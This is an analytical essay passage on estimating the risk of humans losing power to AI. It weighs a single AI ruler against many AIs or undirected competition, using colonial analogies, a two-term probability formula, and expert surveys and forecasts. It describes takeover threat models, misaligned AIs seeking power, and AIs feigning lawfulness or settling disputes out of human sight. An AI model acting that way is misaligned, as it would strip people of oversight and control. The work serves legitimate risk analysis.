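When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had many enemies. The nearby state of Tlaxcala fought him at first and then joined him. By the time Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies were fighting beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards.

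The Spaniards were rivals too. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. According to Spanish accounts, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma exchanged messages with Narváez. But Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited most of his men, so the rivalry ended up strengthening the invasion.

Tlaxcala had great bargaining power while Cortés needed its soldiers. Once their common enemy was gone, it had no other strong power to turn to, and it came under Spanish rule. Its help did earn it a promise from the Spanish king in 1535 never to give Tlaxcala to a private lord, and its nobles kept their own town council. Huejotzingo, another ally, did worse, and in 1560 its council wrote to the king to protest heavy taxes.

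People who helped one AI defeat another could find themselves in the same position. Their help would be most useful before the victory, and the winner would decide afterwards how much of its promise to keep.

### How Siam stayed independent

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France demanded the land east of the Mekong, most of which is now in Laos. Siam hoped for British help, but Britain advised it to accept.

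But Britain did not want a border with France in the middle of Siam. In 1896 the two empires agreed that neither would send troops into the central river basin without the other's consent. Siam was useful to both as a buffer, and either would have risked war with the other by seizing it. King Chulalongkorn also reformed the government, which gave foreigners fewer excuses to intervene.

The agreement left the rest of the country exposed. Siam gave up more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and gave Britain its claims to four Malay states in 1909. It had also accepted limits on its import taxes and let many foreigners answer to their own consuls instead of Siamese courts.

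| Weaker party | Outside allies | Usefulness to the strong | Cost of conquest | Agreements among the strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most African states | Few, and unreliable | A source of labour, which invited coercion | Low | Divided the land and restricted arms sales |
| Ethiopia | Sold it weapons, but did not save it in 1935 | Limited | High in 1896, lower by 1935 | Did not prevent the second invasion |
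| Tlaxcala | None once Tenochtitlan had fallen | High until victory | Low after victory | Spain had no European rival in Mexico |
| Siam | Britain would not fight for it | High, as a buffer | High, because of the other empire | Protected the centre but not the edges |

In these cases, rivalry protected the weak best when each strong power would rather leave a territory alone than see the other take it. It helped much less when the strong powers could divide the territory between them.

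### Where the comparison breaks down

Colonial rulers needed local farmers, porters and soldiers, so they usually had reasons to keep people alive, whereas AIs with good robots might not need human labour. The colonised could also learn to use European weapons and methods, and most of Africa regained its independence within about a century. People might never catch up with AIs if the AIs kept improving faster.

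Other differences favour people. People build the AIs and write the laws that AIs first work under, whereas Africans had no part in designing European armies. Some AIs may also be loyal to humans. Assadi adds that even conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands under British rule until 1948. He regards Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed Aboriginal society in the nineteenth century, as the clearest case where taking everything may have served the conquerors' interests. The two societies met suddenly and had no common institutions. Assadi therefore expects people to be safer if AIs join the economy gradually and come to rely on its laws.

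A buffer is harder to imagine among AIs, because copies of rival systems can run in the same building. The closest equivalent might be a chip factory that two AIs both depend on, and that each would rather leave to humans than let the other control. People would lose that protection if each AI built its own factory or the two agreed to share one.

### What would show that legal protection could last

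Researchers could test whether AIs treat theft from a human as a sign that the thief might cheat them too. One AI would cheat either a human or another AI, and an AI that had observed this would then decide whether to trade with the cheater. If the observer became equally wary in both cases, that would support Hanson and Assadi, while wariness only when the victim was an AI would favor Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers could then repeat the test after letting the AIs examine each other's weights, to see whether AIs with a better way to check trustworthiness ignore how other AIs treat humans.

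Outside the laboratory, it would be encouraging if AIs used the same courts and property records as people and reported other AIs that stole from humans, even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. It would be a bad sign if they began to settle disputes among themselves through a separate system that people could neither use nor understand.

If AIs kept their promises to people who had nothing left to offer them, even when the AIs could profit by breaking those promises and had no reason to expect punishment, that would be stronger evidence than years of obedience to the law. A misaligned AI has every reason to obey the law while people can still punish it.

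## How probability estimates change when no singleton is required

People might lose their influence to a single AI ruler, to several AIs, or to competition that nobody directs. If the chance of a single ruler falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the other two outcomes don't become less likely just because of that. The total risk would fall to 2 per cent only if disempowerment required a single ruler.

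### A formula with two terms

Let *s* be the chance that a misaligned AI singleton forms, *h*₁ the chance that humans are disempowered if one does, and *h*₀ the chance that they are disempowered if none does. Then

total risk = *s* × *h*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *h*₀.

Suppose that *s* is 10 per cent, that a misaligned singleton would be certain to disempower humanity, and that *h*₀ is also 10 per cent. The total is

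(0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 19%.

New evidence then cuts the chance of a singleton to 2 per cent, and the total becomes

(0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0.10) = 11.8%.

The 80 per cent fall in the risk from a single ruler has reduced the total risk by only 38 per cent. Even proof that no misaligned singleton could ever form would leave a 10 per cent risk. Concluding that the total is now 2 per cent means assuming that *h*₀ is zero.

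| Risk if no misaligned singleton forms (*h*₀) | Total when *s* is 10% | Total when *s* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 19% | 11.8% |
| 30% | 37% | 31.4% |

Each future belongs in only one of the two terms. A future in which several AIs defeat humanity and only later build a singleton belongs in the second term, because the singleton had no part in the defeat. The second term also covers futures in which a human dictator rules through obedient AI, if the estimate includes them.

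Evidence about singletons may change *h*₀ too. Suppose the leading companies turn out to be closer together than people expected. Some futures in which one AI would have pulled ahead then become futures with several strong AIs, which may be more dangerous than the average future without a singleton. If humans lose power in half of the 8 per cent of futures that have moved, the total is

2% + (90% × 10%) + (8% × 50%) = 15%.

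The total depends on why a singleton has become less likely. If the evidence instead showed that misaligned goals are rarer than people feared, *h*₀ would probably fall along with *s*. Halving *h*₀ to 5 per cent would lower the total to 6.9 per cent.

### Counting the same future twice

People who accept that there are several routes to disempowerment can make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to a coalition of AIs, 8 per cent to the seizure of critical systems, and 6 per cent to the capture of a powerful government. The total depends on how the three overlap:

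- If no two can happen in the same future, the total is 24 per cent.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.94), or about 22 per cent.
- If AIs could seize critical systems or a government only by forming a coalition first, the second and third routes lie inside the first, and the total is 10 per cent.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by taking the routes in order and estimating the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have not happened.

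Overlap between risks matters more as the list gets longer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180 per cent, so their sum can't be the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance would be 85 per cent or more if the risks were independent, but only about 21.5 per cent if the others caused catastrophes only when the most likely one did.

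Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They also count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and either could leave human institutions in charge.

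### Changing what counts

An estimate can also rise because its author has widened the definition of disaster. Imagine a forecaster who thinks about a hundred equally likely futures and sorts them like this:

| What happens | Futures | Risk if this and every row above it count |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 4 | 4% |
| People survive, but AIs run the world without them | 5 | 9% |
| A few people rule everyone else through obedient AI | 6 | 15% |
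| People run the Earth, and AIs run the rest of the galaxy | 5 | 20% |
| People keep their influence | 80 | – |

The forecaster could truthfully report a risk of 4 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on the question. If one survey asked about extinction and a later one about any lasting loss of influence, the answers might rise fivefold even if nobody had become more worried.

Published estimates cover different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of "doom" that include 20 per cent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, 46 per cent from Christiano and more than 95 per cent from Yudkowsky. It notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe, and that many of those listed gave no date. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes from an interview, covers something going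 wrong with the model itself, people or states misusing it, and conflict it provokes among them. Comparing or averaging that figure with an estimate of takeover by misaligned AI would make little sense.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's numbers are out of date, since he published them in 2021, but he explained his reasoning clearly enough to show where a singleton would enter it. He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

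| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AIs that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| AIs that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
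| Their power-seeking, taken together, permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

None of the premises requires a single AI to take control. The number of AIs mainly affects the fifth premise, disempowerment, and Carlsmith didn't divide its 40 per cent between one ruler and many. Suppose, for illustration, that if the first four premises are true, there is a 20 per cent chance of a misaligned singleton, which would certainly disempower people, and a 25 per cent chance of disempowerment without one. The total chance of disempowerment is then 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.25), or 40 per cent. If the chance of a singleton fell to 4 per cent, the probability of the fifth premise would fall to 28 per cent and Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5.1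 to 3.6 per cent.

Carlsmith describes his figure as a lower bound for power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He also deliberately leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, or does fatal harm without seeking power. The estimate therefore omits much of what belongs in *h*₀. It also ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises.

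A similar argument in the philosophical literature sets a deadline of 2100 and leaves readers to supply the probabilities. Its steps are that people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will succeed. The last step is nearly true by definition, because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried. A reader who gave each of the first four steps 80 per cent would arrive at a 41 per cent chance of disempowerment, and one who gave each 60 per cent would arrive at 13 per cent.

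This argument doesn't need a singleton either, because the AI has to be able to overcome people but not necessarily other AIs. The result is again a lower bound, since people might lose their influence without any AI trying to take it.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

One older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), did separate a single ruler from other dangers. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible.

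Of the five scenarios, only "Superintelligence" involved a single AI that quickly became able to dominate the world. In a second, several AIs accidentally learned to seek influence and later turned on people. In a third, AIs pursued easily measured goals instead of the ones people cared about. The other two were war and deliberate misuse, and there was also an option for anything else.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the average was between 15 and 18 per cent. The median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave the single-AI scenario 5 per cent or less.

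These figures are shares of the total risk, so using them in the formula requires assuming a total. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent and a single ruler accounts for 16 per cent of it. Then *s* is 1.6 per cent and the other routes contribute 8.4 per cent. Cutting *s* by four-fifths would lower the total only to about 8.8 per cent. So on these researchers' average view, even a large fall in the singleton risk would have left most of the total risk in place.

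Respondents still seemed worried about takeover. The median respondent gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined share of 50 per cent. (The three separate medians add up to less than 40 per cent, because medians can't be added like probabilities.) 69 per cent said they now thought the single-AI scenario less likely than when they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may have come to expect another disaster first.

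The survey's scenarios overlapped somewhat, as one of its organisers acknowledged in the comments. Its definition of catastrophe was also very broad, and technically included a nuclear war that happened because people had *failed* to develop an AI that could have prevented it. The organisers advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide, and opinions may have changed a great deal since 2020. But such data remained scarce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still listed the question of which scenarios experts find most plausible as a gap in existing surveys.

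### Critch's two risks

Critch's estimate is an example of correctly adding the probabilities of separate routes. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, a 2024 post, Critch gave a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first few AIs with general human-level abilities and die as a result. Critch gave a further 50 per cent chance that they would survive that stage but gradually hand over the economy to machines and die out by about 2050, for a total of 85 per cent.

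A reader asked whether the two estimates overlapped. Critch replied that the 50 per cent covered only futures in which no loss of control had come first. If people lost control of an AI and it then automated industry until they died, that future counted towards the 35 per cent. The two estimates can therefore be added, though both are Critch's own judgement.

Critch put the second risk at 50 per cent of all futures, but it arises only in the 65 per cent in which people get through the first stage. Critch therefore thought that humanity would still die out in 50/65, or about 77 per cent, of those futures. If safety research reduced the first risk from 35 to 7 per cent and the second stayed at 77 per cent of the remaining futures, the total risk would fall only from 85 to about 79 per cent.

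Neither number is the chance of a singleton. An AI that escaped control might kill everyone without ruling the world. The second risk explicitly involves many actors, and Critch expected it partly because between 1 and 10 per cent of people might accept machines as humanity's successors. Making AI obedient would not prevent this outcome if the AIs obeyed those people.

Critch's estimate covers only extinction, so it leaves out futures in which people survive without influence. A reader who accepted all of Critch's reasoning about the economy but expected the machines to leave people some land and food would give a much lower chance of extinction and perhaps the same chance of disempowerment.

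### Newer surveys

The best-known survey question does not specify a cause, so it covers a world run by many AIs as well as a world run by one. In 2023 researchers asked people who work on AI how likely it was that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent.

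The computer scientist Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without saying how it would come about. An open question helps in estimating the total risk because respondents can include routes that nobody has described yet. But nobody can tell from the answers how much the estimates should change when one route becomes less likely.

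Answers also depend on who is asked. Before the discussion at a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their average estimate was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the 2023 question. Models learn from what people have written, including earlier estimates, so their answers are not independent expert evidence. Each model also had to choose one main cause from four categories, which prevented double-counting but left no way to record a disaster with several causes.

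The most recent expert forecasts, made in May and June for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

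This definition requires neither a singleton nor disempowerment. A war that killed a billion people but left governments in charge would meet it, while a bloodless takeover would not. Assuming rapid progress, the same experts gave about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That could be a step towards rule by a few people, but the forecast of deaths does not measure it.

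| Estimate | Does it assume a singleton? | Losses of power that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | No | Rule by people with obedient AI, and loss of influence without power-seeking |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 answers | In one of five scenarios | None that the respondent considers an existential catastrophe |
| Critch, 2024 | No | Any in which humans survive |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | No | Any that are temporary or not severe |
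| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | No | Any without mass deaths |

### A disaster without a main cause

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak considers misuse, misaligned AI, the concentration of power and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries as possible causes of a bad outcome. Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI went badly, it would most likely be a "hot mess" of many smaller problems combined, rather than the result of a single cause.

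In Barak's example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a shortage of computing power widens the gap between rich and poor. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to laboratories and national security use. China starts its own secret programme. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

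A forecaster who estimated each danger separately could miss this future. The job losses, the attack and the restrictions are each too small to count as a catastrophe, so the forecaster might give each a probability near zero and arrive at a total that is too low. A list of routes can therefore count some futures twice and omit others. Estimating *h*₀ directly and comparing it with the sum of the separate routes would reveal some of these gaps.

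Barak's guess suggests that most of the danger lies outside the singleton term, but it doesn't indicate how large *h*₀ is. The guess is about which bad outcome is most likely, and Barak expects things to go well on balance. A "very bad" outcome in the essay also doesn't have to be a permanent loss of influence for nearly all humans, and might affect mainly the United States.

Barak also warns that a measure against one danger may increase another. Suppose a government lets only a few closely supervised companies use the strongest AI. This halves the chance of a misaligned singleton, from 10 to 5 per cent, but it also concentrates power and raises *h*₀ from 10 to 16 per cent. The total becomes

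0.05 + (0.95 × 0.16) = 20.2%,

which is slightly worse than the 19 per cent at the start. A government that tracked only the first term would consider the policy a great success.

### What slower progress would change

Slower progress should lower *s*, because rivals would have longer to catch up. It would not necessarily lower *h*₀, because companies can replace workers and governments can come to depend on AI at almost any speed. If only *s* changes, the total falls from 19 to 11.8 per cent, as in the first example.

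*h*₀ is likely to fall as well. Carlsmith argues that slower progress would give people more experience with misbehaving AIs that are still weak enough to correct, and more time to pass laws and change how later AIs are built. The experts who responded to the Forecasting Research Institute mostly agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt.

But Carlsmith thinks relying on early warnings is too optimistic, and compares the case to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientists began to agree about the danger in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a problem decades later. Gradual loss of influence is more like climate change than a sudden attack, since there is no single day when people have to act.

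A longer transition also means a longer period of exposure. Suppose that while people are handing work and authority to AI, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they lose their influence for good. Over ten years the risk is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

and over thirty years it is about 26 per cent. If slower progress cut the chance of a singleton to 2 per cent but stretched the transition from ten years to thirty, the total would be about 27.5 per cent, well above the original 19. To keep *h*₀ where it was, people would have to use the extra time to reduce the yearly risk to about a third of a per cent. Whether slower progress makes people safer overall therefore depends a great deal on what they do with the time.

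In the expert forecasts, the risk of mass death is five times lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. But the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI is by 2030. In the slow scenario it is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about how much safer it would be to reach the same abilities more gradually.

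Delay may also explain part of the difference. An estimate with a deadline, such as Carlsmith's 2070, falls if the dangerous systems arrive after that date, even if the eventual risk is the same. To separate the two effects, forecasters could ask about the first thirty years after AI can do most human work, and ask for separate estimates of *s* and *h*₀.
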